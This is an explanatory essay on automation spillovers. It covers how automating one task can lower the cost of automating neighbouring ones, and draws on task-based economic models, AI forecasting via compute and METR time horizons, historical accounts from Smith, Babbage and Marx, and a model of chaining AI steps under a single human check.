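# How automating one task makes nearby tasks cheaper to automate, and what this means for the path to full automation

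## Tasks, workflows and how forecasters count automation

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Economists usually study it one task at a time, by splitting a job into tasks and counting those a machine could do at lower cost than a person. But tasks are seldom so separate. An automation spillover occurs when automating one task lowers the cost or difficulty of automating another. For example, when an accounts office hands one task to software, it often has to put the related documents into a fixed format and keep better records, which may make the next task cheaper to automate. The size of these spillovers matters for forecasting how fast AI will take over a whole job or a whole economy, because the usual models leave them out.

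### From a job to a list of tasks

Most studies take their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* page lists 28 tasks for bookkeeping clerks, of whom the United States had about 1.6 million in 2024. The tasks include matching order forms with invoices, coding documents according to company procedures, processing payroll, preparing cheques for utilities and taxes, and reconciling the firm's records with the bank's. A few entries are odd. For example, complying with company policy is a requirement of every other task, and operating a 10-key calculator is a way of doing several of them. So any figure for the share of tasks that AI can do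 depends a little on how the list was written.

The list also leaves out the order of the work. After an office sends a purchase order and receives an invoice, a clerk matches the two, codes the expense, pays the invoice and later checks the payment against the bank statement. A workflow is an ordered set of tasks like this, in which the output of one is the input of the next. Two tasks are adjacent if one feeds the other, or if they use the same data or skills. O\*NET's entry for the clerk includes none of these links, so a measure that adds up the listed tasks also leaves them out.

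Estimates also depend on the size of the unit being rated. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) had a language model play the worker and break each task into steps, then estimated how much time AI would save. When it required moderate or large savings, it predicted less exposure to AI than earlier work that rated whole tasks, because the breakdown revealed bottlenecks that a single rating had hidden.

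### The cost rule

The standard theory is the task model, which Restrepo (2023) sets out in *Automation*. Making a product requires a set of tasks, and within each task a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes. For example, a welding robot and a human welder both produce welds. The firm picks whichever is cheaper. If a clerk earns *w* an hour and finishes *n* units of a task in that time, labour costs *w/n* per unit, and the firm automates the task when a machine costs less than that.

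The median bookkeeping clerk earned $24.36 an hour in 2025. If the clerk matches a hypothetical 20 invoices an hour, each match costs about $1.22 in wages. An employer would switch to software that costs 40 cents a match, but not to software that costs $2.

Counting only running costs, AI is much cheaper than people for many small desk tasks. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.5% of answers right at an average cost of under 25 cents a task, a fraction of what people earn for the same work on online experiment platforms. A much smaller model reached 78% for three cents. But somebody has to catch the best models' wrong answers, which were roughly one in six. The 25 cents also excludes the integration cost, which is what an organisation spends to fit a machine into its work, apart from the cost of the machine. In a small office, the integration cost could easily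 exceed the running cost.

Li and colleagues include accuracy in the rule. Good accuracy is fairly cheap to reach, but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so in their model a firm often stops between the two and keeps people for the rest of the task. They call this partial automation. The term can also describe a workflow in which machines do some tasks and people do the others, which is the sense that matters for spillovers.

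### Why the rule takes tasks one at a time

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) set out a fuller version of this framework. Each task *x* has its own machine productivity, ψ(*x*), which is zero where no machine can yet do the task. New technology arrives from outside the model and raises ψ for some set of tasks. Each task then goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest unit cost. The framework assumes that ψ(*x*) depends only on *x*, so when a firm automates invoice matching, machines become no better or worse at coding documents.

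In this model, tasks affect one another only through wages. When machines take over some of a group's tasks, the group's relative wage falls, and tasks at the margin shift towards that group. For example, if clerks become cheaper to employ, using software for their other tasks saves less money. This wage effect slows further automation among the same workers, whereas a spillover would speed it up. To include spillovers, ψ(*x*) would have to depend on which other tasks machines already perform.

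Economists have a good reason to leave out the effect of automating one task on the cost of automating others. If each task's productivities are fixed independently, then under some technical conditions every task has one cheapest producer and the economy has one equilibrium. But choosing the cheapest producer task by task can give the wrong answer when tasks share a cost. Suppose automating invoice matching would save an office $10,000 and cost $12,000, including $6,000 to convert every invoice to one digital format. Automating expense coding would save and cost the same amounts and require the same conversion. Neither project is worth doing alone, but together they would save $20,000 and cost $18,000, because the office would pay for the conversion only once.

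### Substitutes, complements and the slowest task

The cost rule determines who does a task, but the firm's overall gain depends on how its tasks combine. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of tasks into a quantity of output. Suppose an office does 10 units a day of each of two tasks, A (matching invoices) and B (resolving the ones that do not match).

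In a Leontief production function, output equals the scarcer of the two. If software raises A to 100 while B stays at 10, output stays at 10. The more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Output = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ works as a dial. As it approaches zero the formula becomes Leontief. Below 1 the tasks are complements, and extra A is a poor replacement for missing B. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough of A can make up for any shortage of B. With B fixed at 10, the formula gives:

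| Elasticity σ | Output when A rises from 10 to 100 | Output when A is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.61 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.83 | 28 | 295 |
| 2 | 43 | no ceiling |

The middle rows come from current forecasting practice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the automation of AI research with a baseline σ of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. In the two-task office, the ceiling is no gain at σ = 0 and nearly thirtyfold growth at σ = 0.83. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how well computing power can replace research labour run from Leontief (σ = 0) to substitutes, so the evidence does little to narrow the range.

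In the table, everyone stays on their current task, but the person the software frees from matching invoices could move to task B. If that doubles B to 20, every finite ceiling in the last column doubles too. Task B still limits output whenever σ is below 1, so some growth economists call such a task a weak link.

Automating A can also make it much more rewarding to automate B, without making it any easier or cheaper. At σ = 0.5, doubling B before the software arrives raises output from 10 to 13. After the software has raised A to 100, doubling B raises output from 18 to 33. This is ordinary complementarity, but it can look just like a spillover to an outside observer, since in both cases the automation of B follows the automation of A.

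### Compute and the share of tasks

Before applying the cost rule, people who forecast AI ask what machines will be able to do at all. Many start from computing power, because AI performance has improved fairly predictably with it. One example is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that connects spending on AI to economic growth.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip when Epoch AI wrote, cost around $30,000 and could perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year. As algorithms improved, the raw compute needed to train a system to a given benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months in the studies that Epoch AI draws on. Effective compute adjusts for these improvements. If new algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, each operation counts double. The training requirement of a task, or of a share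 of tasks, is the effective compute needed to train a system that can do it.

An AI system is trained once and can then run in any number of copies, but each use takes inference compute. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. Epoch AI assumes that ten to a hundred times more inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, but only up to a point, so a system can't do tasks far beyond its trained abilities however long it runs. Broadly, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" it can supply for them.

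Epoch AI orders all the labour tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and assumes that the share AI can do rises steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute until AI can do every task, which counts as full automation here. If the first new tasks came within reach at 10³⁰ operations and the last at 10³⁶ (again invented figures), each tenfold increase would add a sixth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. The distance between those two compute levels is close to the "effective FLOP gap" in Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model. Forecasters want this curve because it shows how fast the human share of the work shrinks, and when tasks are complementary, that share limits output. Epoch AI's model also makes the task-by-task assumption, since a task's place in the order is fixed whatever firms have already automated around it. Epoch AI lists this simple, static set of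 tasks among the model's limitations.

Nobody observes the curve directly. Tadepalli points out that no full list of tasks exists even for AI research, which AI companies can watch from the inside, let alone a record of which tasks AI does. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of tasks that AI does from task length. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer, fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Across the plausible range for the curve's steepness, that figure runs from 30% to 73%.

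Together, the central numbers imply that about nine tenths of the remaining human-only research work would come within AI's reach in a single year. "Within reach" here means that AI can succeed half the time on tasks like METR's, which does not imply that any laboratory will have handed over nine tenths of its work.

### What AI could do, what would pay, and what firms have done

Much confusion about automation comes from mixing up the share of tasks that AI could do, the share that would be worth automating at current costs, and the share that organisations have automated.

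Exposure scores estimate what AI could do. In the best-known set, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues gave a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, averaged these scores and got 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones, the group that includes bookkeeping clerks. A task can score 1 even if a clerk still does it, but twice as fast, so these averages are not the share of work that AI could automate. But the scores reflect the models of early 2023, so they may well understate what current systems can do.

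The share of work that is worth automating is usually much smaller than the share that AI could technically do. Li and colleagues studied 420 visual tasks that computer vision could in principle do. For a firm building its own system, automation was worth the cost for only about 11% of the pay that goes to those tasks. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves the whole economy and spreads the development cost over many customers. The technology is the same in both cases, so this measure can change a lot even when AI's abilities don't.

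The evidence on what firms have automated is mostly indirect. Anthropic counts a task as covered once it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to use in which Claude does the task on its own and half weight to use in which a person works alongside it. By this measure, coverage of computer and mathematical work was 33%. Authorising drug refills, one of the tasks with the top exposure score, did not appear in the data. Anthropic lists legal constraints, specific software requirements and the need for human checks among the likely reasons for such gaps.

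The figures of 33 and 94 count different things, and the lower one covers a single company's products, so the difference between them does not measure unused potential. Users whom Anthropic (2026) later surveyed reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the company's coverage measure suggested. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O\*NET and found AI use across at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. An earlier study of Claude conversations put that share at 4%.

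Business surveys are even less precise. Anthropic (2025) tracked adoption using a US survey question about whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. A firm that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot and a firm that had automated its whole accounts department would both answer yes.

Exposure predicts use to some extent, but *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers European workplaces, reports wide differences in adoption between occupations with similar exposure. It attributes them to differences in workers and workplaces. Spillovers could easily go unnoticed in differences like these. An office that already keeps every invoice in one digital format gets the same exposure score as one that still works from paper, although the first may need to spend much less before software can take over the next task.

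## How automating one task standardises the work around it

The money an office saves by already having digital invoices is an automation spillover only if the office has them because of earlier automation. If it has them because its suppliers prefer to send files, the saving is not a spillover. A definition of spillover therefore has to compare the same task in the same workplace with and without the earlier automation.

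### Defining the effect

Let c_j(A) be the cost of automating task *j* when machines already do the tasks in the set A. It covers the machine itself, the integration cost, and whatever the firm must spend to put the work into a state that the machine can handle. If machines do none of the tasks yet, A is the empty set, ∅. A spillover from task *i* to task *j* exists when

c_j({i}) < c_j(∅)

and its size is the gap between the two. Both costs refer to the same date, so a general fall in software prices does not count, and neither includes the money spent on task *i*.

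Take the small office that had to spend $6,000 on converting its invoices before it could automate either matching or expense coding. Automating expense coding costs it $12,000 at the start and $6,000 once it has automated matching, so the spillover is $6,000. The spillover in the other direction is also $6,000, which is no accident. If automating both tasks costs the same total in either order, then

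c_i(∅) + c_j({i}) = c_j(∅) + c_i({j})

and rearranging this gives c_j(∅) − c_j({i}) = c_i(∅) − c_i({j}). The two spillovers differ only when the order changes the total, for example because one system has to run for a year before it yields the records that the other needs.

Spillovers from several tasks overlap. Once one project has digitised the invoices, another project that would also have digitised them does not further reduce the cost of automating the next task. So an effect that is large for the first few tasks may be small for later ones.

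The gap can also be negative. An office might buy matching software that stores its records in a format no other program can read, then have to pay for a converter before it can automate payments. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a cost like this in a growth model. Keeping the whole system flexible becomes more expensive as machines take over more tasks, and one parameter sets how quickly this lock-in cost rises. A higher lock-in cost makes a planner stop automating earlier if the output gained from each further task falls steeply enough. But the model automates tasks in a fixed order, so it cannot distinguish costs caused by earlier automation from costs that rise because later tasks are harder.

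Economists also use "spillover" for an effect on labour costs. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), a "negative price spillover" means that automating one task lowers the marginal cost of having people do the other. Like the wage effect in the standard task model, this makes automating that other task less attractive without changing c_j.

### What changes when a machine takes over a task

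Suppose an office buys software to extract the supplier, amount and order number from each invoice, which a clerk used to type into the accounts. To make this work, the office asks suppliers to send files instead of paper, put the order number in a fixed place and use one date format. It makes these changes for invoice entry, but they also mean that the invoice-matching program it buys a year later has to handle one layout rather than hundreds. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) describes reducing the variation between repetitions of a task as a general way to make the task easier for a machine.

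Automating a task also standardises its output. A clerk can pass on an invoice with "seems fine, ask Maria about the freight" written in the margin, and a colleague will understand. Software produces a record with the same fields every time, so another program can read it without anyone retyping it.

Something similar happens with physical goods. Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) describes how, in the English pin trade, pins came from the tinning workshop in bowls, pointing in all directions, and women lined them up with a comb before fixing them in paper. It also describes an American machine that held the pin throughout. One forceps carried the cut wire to a lathe for grinding, another carried it to a finer mill, and another moved it to the clamp that formed the head. Each device received the pin in a known position, so none of them had to find it or turn it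 round.

The entry software will be unable to process some invoices, such as those that are handwritten or lack an order number. The office has to send these to a person, so it now separates them from the routine ones and records why each one failed. A matching program can then start with the routine invoices alone, which are easier to handle than the old mixed pile. The recorded reasons also help anyone who wants to automate the exceptions, but those cases are few and unusual, which makes them harder to automate. *Is AI about automation, or augmentation?* (Candelon, Salha and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by consultants and an investor, lists exceptions and one-off work among the main obstacles to full automation.

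Clerks also know things they have never told anyone, for example that one supplier always adds a delivery charge that the purchase order leaves out. Autor (2014) argues in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that much of the history of computerisation follows from this gap between what people know and what they can state, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in 1966. Before software can handle that supplier's invoices correctly, somebody has to turn the clerk's knowledge into a rule, and the office can reuse the rule when it automates payment approval. This helps only with tasks that use the knowledge written down in the rule. What the clerk knows about calming an angry supplier stays unrecorded, because invoice entry doesn't require it.

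Software can also log each correction, which clerks rarely did when they fixed each other's mistakes by hand. The office can then work out how often entries are wrong and which suppliers cause the errors, and it can use the log to test the next program. Frey and Osborne point out that nobody can tell how good a handwriting-recognition program is without samples of many people's handwriting to test it on. Similarly, Google could compare translation programs by using United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. Correction records can also help train the next machine, and *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds a growth model around data that accumulate in this way.

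Some savings don't depend on standardisation. To install its first program, the office may have to pay for a link to its accounting system, a security review and staff training, and it can reuse all three for the next program.

Marx made a similar point about steam in *Capital Volume One* (1867). The machines in a mill shared an engine and part of the shafting that carried its power. Marx quotes an estimate from the 1850s that one horsepower could drive 450 spindles on a self-acting mule, a type of spinning machine, or 15 looms, so very little of the engine's cost fell on each yard of cloth. A mill owner who had bought an engine for spinning could add looms without buying another engine, if the first had power to spare. AI tasks can also share a person's time. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), checking a run of AI steps takes the same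 effort however long the run is.

Standardisation helps with a narrower range of tasks than sharing installation costs does. A fixed invoice format helps only with tasks that use invoices, and a written rule helps only where the same judgement comes up again. A security review or a spare server could help with almost any task in the firm. So if the effect comes mostly from shared installation costs, it should show up across the whole firm, and if it comes mostly from standardisation, it should show up mainly in tasks closely related to the one the firm automated first.

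### An illustration

In this invented example, automating invoice matching would save an office $100,000 a year for three years, after which the office expects to replace the system. The project would cost $400,000 if invoices were still on paper, but $150,000 if the office had already automated invoice entry and so had digital records. The office would therefore lose $100,000 in the first case and gain $150,000 in the second. The spillover from automating entry is the $250,000 reduction in the cost of automating matching, which is profitable only after entry is automated. This remains true if the savings are discounted by 10% a year, which lowers them from $300,000 to about $249,000.

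The same spillover can leave other offices' decisions unchanged:

| Yearly saving from matching | Saving over three years | Net result from paper | Net result with digital invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $120,000 | −$280,000 | −$30,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 | +$150,000 |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | +$200,000 | +$450,000 |

The office with the smallest saving never automates matching, and the one with the largest would automate it even if it had to work from paper. The spillover changes the decision only for offices whose total saving lies between $150,000 and $400,000. Forecasters therefore need to know how many tasks fall in the range where a spillover changes the decision, as well as how large each spillover is.

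The $250,000 is also not all gain. If the invoice-entry project spent $200,000 on converting documents, the office has already paid for most of the spillover, and the benefit is that it doesn't have to pay again.

Better AI can shrink the spillover while speeding up automation. Suppose a new program can match paper invoices from photographs, so the cost from paper falls to $200,000 while the cost with digital invoices stays at $150,000. The spillover drops to $50,000, but the office in the middle row now automates matching without first automating invoice entry. This is already happening to some extent. Candelon and colleagues observed in 2024 that language models had made even live conversations with customers regular enough to automate. Fixed formats probably matter less for current AI than they did for older software, although a program that can read any format still needs access to the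 accounts and a rule about delivery charges.

### From divided labour to systems of machines

In *Of The Division of Labor* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people made more than 48,000 pins a day by splitting pin-making into separate operations. He argued that dividing work into simple operations also led to the invention of labour-saving machines, because workers who give their whole attention to one operation are more likely to find a quicker way of doing it.

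One of Smith's examples fits the opposite order better. Early steam engines needed a boy to open and close a valve as the piston rose and fell. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine so that the engine worked the valve. The story is probably a legend, but it illustrates the mechanism. The engine had a regular stroke, so the valve had to open at the same point each time, and the engine could supply both the timing and the force. Automating the main task had made the valve cheap to automate, because the only extra part needed was a piece of string.

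Babbage described how divided labour leads to machines. A worker who only cuts metal on a lathe learns that one angle gives the cleanest cut, and thinks of fixing the tool at that angle. The tool also has to move slowly and in a straight line, which suggests driving it with a screw, and this leads to the slide rest. Once every operation has its own simple tool, connecting the tools to one power source makes a machine. Marx, in the *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, largely accepted this account, but stressed that the division of labour also creates the simple tools.

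Babbage's most telling example is mental work. Revolutionary France wanted a huge set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who was in charge of producing them, came across a copy of Smith's book in a shop and got the idea of manufacturing the tables like pins. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with good mathematics turned the formulas into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

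Addition was enough because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. So anyone who starts with the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can extend the table of squares indefinitely by adding. Babbage was building a calculating engine to do this.

De Prony had standardised the sums long before any engine could do them, but Babbage expected the engine to change other people's work in turn. He predicted that once it had replaced the sixty to eighty human calculators, mathematicians would rethink their methods of turning formulas into numbers to make the engine easier to use. This is close to the modern claim, since automating one task gives people a reason to reorganise the task that feeds it. It falls short of that claim because work reorganised to suit a machine is not always easier to automate, and the mathematicians'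 job might have become harder.

Marx extended the argument from the single machine to the factory. In a workshop of craftsmen, each step had to suit the person doing it. With machinery, engineers could divide the process into phases without considering what a person could do by hand, then look for a machine for each phase. Each machine fed the next, so their numbers, sizes and speeds had to be in fixed proportions. Marx thought such a system improved as machinery, rather than people, moved the material between phases.

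Candelon and colleagues quote Marx on this point and conclude that machines perform best when they deal with other machines. One of their examples is Taurus, a project the London Stock Exchange began in 1983 to replace its paper-based system and abandoned in 1993, after losing an estimated £75 million. They blame the failure on the need to keep human registrars as middlemen, whose own systems had to connect to the exchange's. The example also shows that automating one task can make nearby tasks harder to automate, because the registrars' existing systems made the new one harder to build.

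More recent writers describe this as changing the environment to suit the machine. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises Autor's argument that engineers have two ways round Polanyi's paradox. They can simplify the surroundings until a limited machine can work in them, which is called environmental control, or they can use machine learning, in which the machine infers from examples the rules that people cannot state. John Danaher, in an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, gives roads and railway tracks as familiar examples of environmental control.

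Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors for its robots to navigate by, so it did not have to solve the general problem of robot navigation. Similarly, builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where robots do not have to cope with bad weather and irregular sites. Frey and Osborne warn, however, that the usual workarounds for handling objects suit only a narrow range of tasks. Floor stickers may well make the next wheeled robot cheaper to introduce, but they do not help a robot arm pick a soft toy out of a box. Frey and Osborne's forecast that highly creative work would resist automation for a decade or two has not held up well, but their point about simplifying tasks does not depend on it.

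### Did automation cause the standardisation?

In this history, standardisation sometimes makes a machine easier to introduce and sometimes results from one. Only standardisation that results from automation can produce a spillover. Suppose a government requires all suppliers to send electronic invoices. For the office in the illustration, the cost of automating matching before anything else is automated falls from $400,000 to $150,000. The office then automates matching, but there is no spillover, because automating invoice entry first would not make matching any cheaper to automate.

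Asking whether the work would have been standardised without the machine is a better test of whether automation was the cause than asking which came first. An office that installs invoice-entry software in June may standardise its invoices in March to prepare for it. De Prony had no calculating machine to prepare for, so automation was not the reason he divided up the sums. It was clearly the reason for Kiva's stickers, since people don't need bar codes to walk around a warehouse.

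The assembly line is closer to de Prony's case. It turned the varied work of artisans into repetitive tasks for unskilled workers, which employers had good reason to want even without robots. Babbage calculated that in the pin trade, where wages ran from 4½ pence to 6 shillings a day, a manufacturer who paid the top rate for every step would have spent three and three-quarter times as much as one who divided the work by skill. Employers can therefore standardise work just to use cheaper labour. Where they have done so, machines may later spread quickly from task to task even if the earlier machines did not make the later ones cheaper.

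### Other reasons why automation comes in clusters

A spillover is one possible reason neighbouring tasks are automated one after another, but at least four other processes can produce the same pattern.

A single technology may improve at many tasks at once. Marx noted that Watt's patent of 1784 described the steam engine as usable throughout mechanical industry, and that some of the uses it listed, such as the steam hammer, arrived only half a century later. Language models are a current example. If a new model can both match invoices and code expenses, an office may automate both tasks in the same year even though automating one did not make the other cheaper to automate. One can test whether there is also a spillover between the tasks by comparing two similar offices that have access to the same model on the same date, when only one has already automated matching. Automating expense coding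 will cost less in that office if there is a spillover, and the same in both if there is only general progress.

This comparison can mislead if both tasks are easy to automate for the same reason. Matching and coding both involve short documents and fairly clear rules, and an office with tidy records will find both easy. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by comparing similar steps in different occupations. They combine O\*NET's task lists with ratings of AI exposure, data on which tasks people use Claude for, and a language model's estimate of the order of the steps in each occupation. They find that AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps, which would not happen if only the nature of the step mattered.

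But the comparison is between different workplaces doing the same step, and those workplaces may differ in other ways. An occupation with fully digital records might use AI for several neighbouring steps without any one of them affecting the others. A better test would use offices that automated matching for reasons unrelated to how easy their work is to automate. For example, a software company might release its matching program in randomly chosen regions first. If expense coding then became cheaper to automate in those regions than elsewhere, similarity between the tasks could not explain the difference.

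Complementarity, as in the two-task office, can also produce this pattern. A bottleneck makes the next task more rewarding to automate, though no cheaper. In Marx's account, mechanical spinning forced weaving to become mechanical too. Plentiful yarn made a power loom worth more to its owner, but not necessarily easier to build. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) uses the O-ring model, in which a single failed step ruins the whole product, to show why automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose a product needs two steps, and an engineer can raise the reliability of one from 50% to 90%. If the other step works half the time, this adds 20 percentage points to the overall success rate. If the other step works nine times in ten, it adds 36. By the same logic, an employer can have more reason to automate the remaining work.

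Babbage's figures for pins show how a change in priorities could be mistaken for a spillover. Making a pound of pins cost 12.9 pence, including 5 pence for fixing the heads and 3.2 pence for putting the pins in paper. If a machine had made heading free, papering would have risen from a quarter of the total cost to two fifths. An owner looking for savings would probably have turned to papering next, even though a papering machine would have cost as much as before.

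To rule out a bottleneck, researchers have to measure the costs of automation separately from its benefits. If suppliers quote the same price for automating the second task before and after the first is automated, and engineers need the same number of hours, then something other than a spillover is creating the demand for the second machine. Firms rarely publish these figures, especially for projects they rejected, so researchers usually see only whether a firm automated a task. It also helps to look at tasks that never delay other work, because a spillover can make them cheaper to automate, while a bottleneck gives firms no reason to automate them.

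Automation can also fund more automation. The managers of an office that gains $150,000 from automating matching may spend it on more software. The money doesn't change the cost of automating other tasks, and the managers could equally spend it on something unrelated to matching, such as a warehouse robot. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing these offices with similar ones that receive an unexpected tax refund of $150,000. If the offices with the refund automate just as much, and in the same tasks, the money is enough to explain the pattern. If there is a spillover, offices that have automated matching will favour tasks that share its documents, rules or equipment, even where credit is so easy to get that a lack of cash never held them back.

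## Why AI takes over runs of neighbouring tasks

When an office uses AI, somebody usually has to check the output, which can take nearly as long as doing the work by hand. But if one check can cover two tasks, giving AI the second task may add very little work, even if AI isn't especially good at that task. Demirer and colleagues build their model of automation around this saving.

### Three ways of doing a task

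In the model, a product requires a fixed sequence of tasks, and output is zero unless all of them succeed. (The paper calls these units "steps" and keeps the word "task" for a block of work that a person handles in one go.) Each task has one of three modes:

- Manual: a person does the task without AI, which takes *h* minutes.
- Augmented: AI does the task, and a person writes the instructions and checks the result, which takes *v* minutes per attempt. AI succeeds with probability *q*, and the person tries again after each failure, so the expected time is *v/q*.
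- Automated: AI does the task and passes the result straight to its next task, without anyone looking at it.

An AI chain is a run of consecutive tasks done by AI, with a single human check at the end. The last task is augmented and all the earlier ones are automated, so AI never works unchecked on a task that stands alone. For example, a data scientist might ask AI for a report, let it find the data and run the analysis, and then check only the report.

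An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every task in it succeeds. If failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

Expected time for a chain = *v* of the last task / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Adding a task to the chain makes failure more likely, and each failure requires another check. But in the model, each check takes the same time however many tasks the chain contains.

### A worked example

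Suppose a clerk has to sort a batch of expenses into categories and then write a summary of them. Sorting takes 10 minutes by hand. AI sorts a batch correctly 80% of the time, but checking its work means going back through the receipts, which takes 9 minutes. The expected time with AI is 9/0.8 = 11.25 minutes, so sorting by hand is faster. The summary takes 8 minutes by hand. AI gets it right 90% of the time and checking it takes 6 minutes, so the expected time with AI is 6/0.9, or about 6.7 minutes, which is faster than writing it by hand.

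| Arrangement | Calculation | Clerk's time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both by hand | 10 + 8 | 18.0 |
| Both by AI, with separate checks | 9/0.8 + 6/0.9 | 17.9 |
| Sorting by hand, summary by AI | 10 + 6/0.9 | 16.7 |
| Both by AI in one chain | 6/(0.8 × 0.9) | 8.3 |

Choosing the faster option for each task separately takes 16.7 minutes in total, twice as long as the chain. Including the sorting in the chain adds only 1.7 minutes of extra attempts and saves 10 minutes of manual work. The 9-minute check doesn't affect the chain's time because nobody does it. The chain remains faster until AI's success rate at sorting falls to 40%, where it also takes 6/(0.4 × 0.9) = 16.7 minutes. At that rate, using AI for the sorting alone would take 22.5 minutes.

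This result depends heavily on which mistakes the last check can catch. A summary may read well and add up correctly even though AI has filed a train ticket under office supplies. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining still saves time if each added task lengthens the check, provided the extra time is less than the task would take on its own. In this example, the chain is the fastest option as long as its check takes less than 12 minutes. If the clerk has to do both of the original checks, which take 15 minutes together, the chain takes 20.8 minutes and becomes the slowest option in the table. So chaining suits work in which early mistakes show up at the end, as when a typing error stops the accounts from balancing.

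The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but AI may well misread the same faded receipt every time. If the clerk gives up after one failure and does everything in the failed attempt by hand, the chain's advantage is smaller, but it is still faster. It takes 6 + 0.28 × 18 = 11.0 minutes on average, against 16.8 for sorting by hand and using AI for the summary.

### When AI takes over a task it does badly

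One of the paper's examples has three tasks in a row:

| Task | By hand (minutes) | Check (minutes) | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each task is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three as a chain takes 15.6 minutes, even though it fails at the middle task seven times in ten.

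Chaining only the middle and last tasks would not be worthwhile, since the pair takes 14.8 minutes as a chain and 10.4 if a person does the middle task. But having a person do the middle task would split the longer chain, and somebody would then have to spend 25 minutes doing the first task. AI takes over the middle task because it links the first task, which is slow for a person but which AI does reliably, to the last, which is quick to check.

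But if AI's success rate at the middle task were 10%, the chain would take 47 minutes and the firm would do better to leave the task to a person. Demirer and colleagues prove that, within a group of three neighbouring tasks like this, making AI more reliable at any of them can move the middle task from a person to AI, but not the reverse. They hold the rest of the workflow fixed, so the proof does not show what happens to the task when the firm rearranges the whole workflow at once.

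Because the cost of each task depends on its neighbours, a firm has to compare whole arrangements. A workflow of 20 tasks has about 166 million of them. A computer can still find the cheapest quickly, by working forward through the tasks and storing the lowest cost of reaching each one:

*C*(*k*) = the smaller of *C*(*k* − 1) + *h*ₖ and the lowest value, over all earlier points *j*, of *C*(*j*) + the cost of a chain from task *j* + 1 to task *k*

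For 20 tasks, this takes a few hundred comparisons. A real firm would have more trouble finding out how reliable AI is at each task and how long each check takes.

### A spillover without standardisation

In the clerk's example, using AI for the summary makes it cheaper to use AI for the sorting. If the cost of automation includes the clerk's time, automating the sorting costs 1.7 minutes per batch instead of 11.25, a spillover of about 9.6 minutes. This is a fall in cost, not just complementarity.

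The saving comes from sharing a person's time, much as Marx's looms and spindles shared an engine. It does not come from standardisation, because the receipts keep their original formats and AI is no better at sorting than before.

The difference affects how long the saving lasts. An office that digitises its invoices for one program still has the digital invoices if it later drops the program. But if the clerk goes back to writing the summary by hand, using AI for the sorting takes 11.25 minutes again. Chaining also works only between consecutive tasks, while a fixed document format can help any task that uses the document.

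The two effects could easily reinforce each other. Clean, consistent receipts would probably raise AI's success rate at sorting, and a one-point rise is worth more when a failure means repeating a whole chain of tasks. The model takes the success rates as given, so it leaves out this interaction.

### Why scattered tasks yield less

Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* gives an example from Peyman Shahidi, one of the model's authors. Lecturing and tutoring involve similar tasks, but a lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI can do several parts of the preparation in a row. A tutor works back and forth with a student, which leaves few uninterrupted runs for AI to take over. The savings from AI could therefore differ between the two jobs even if both had the same number of suitable tasks.

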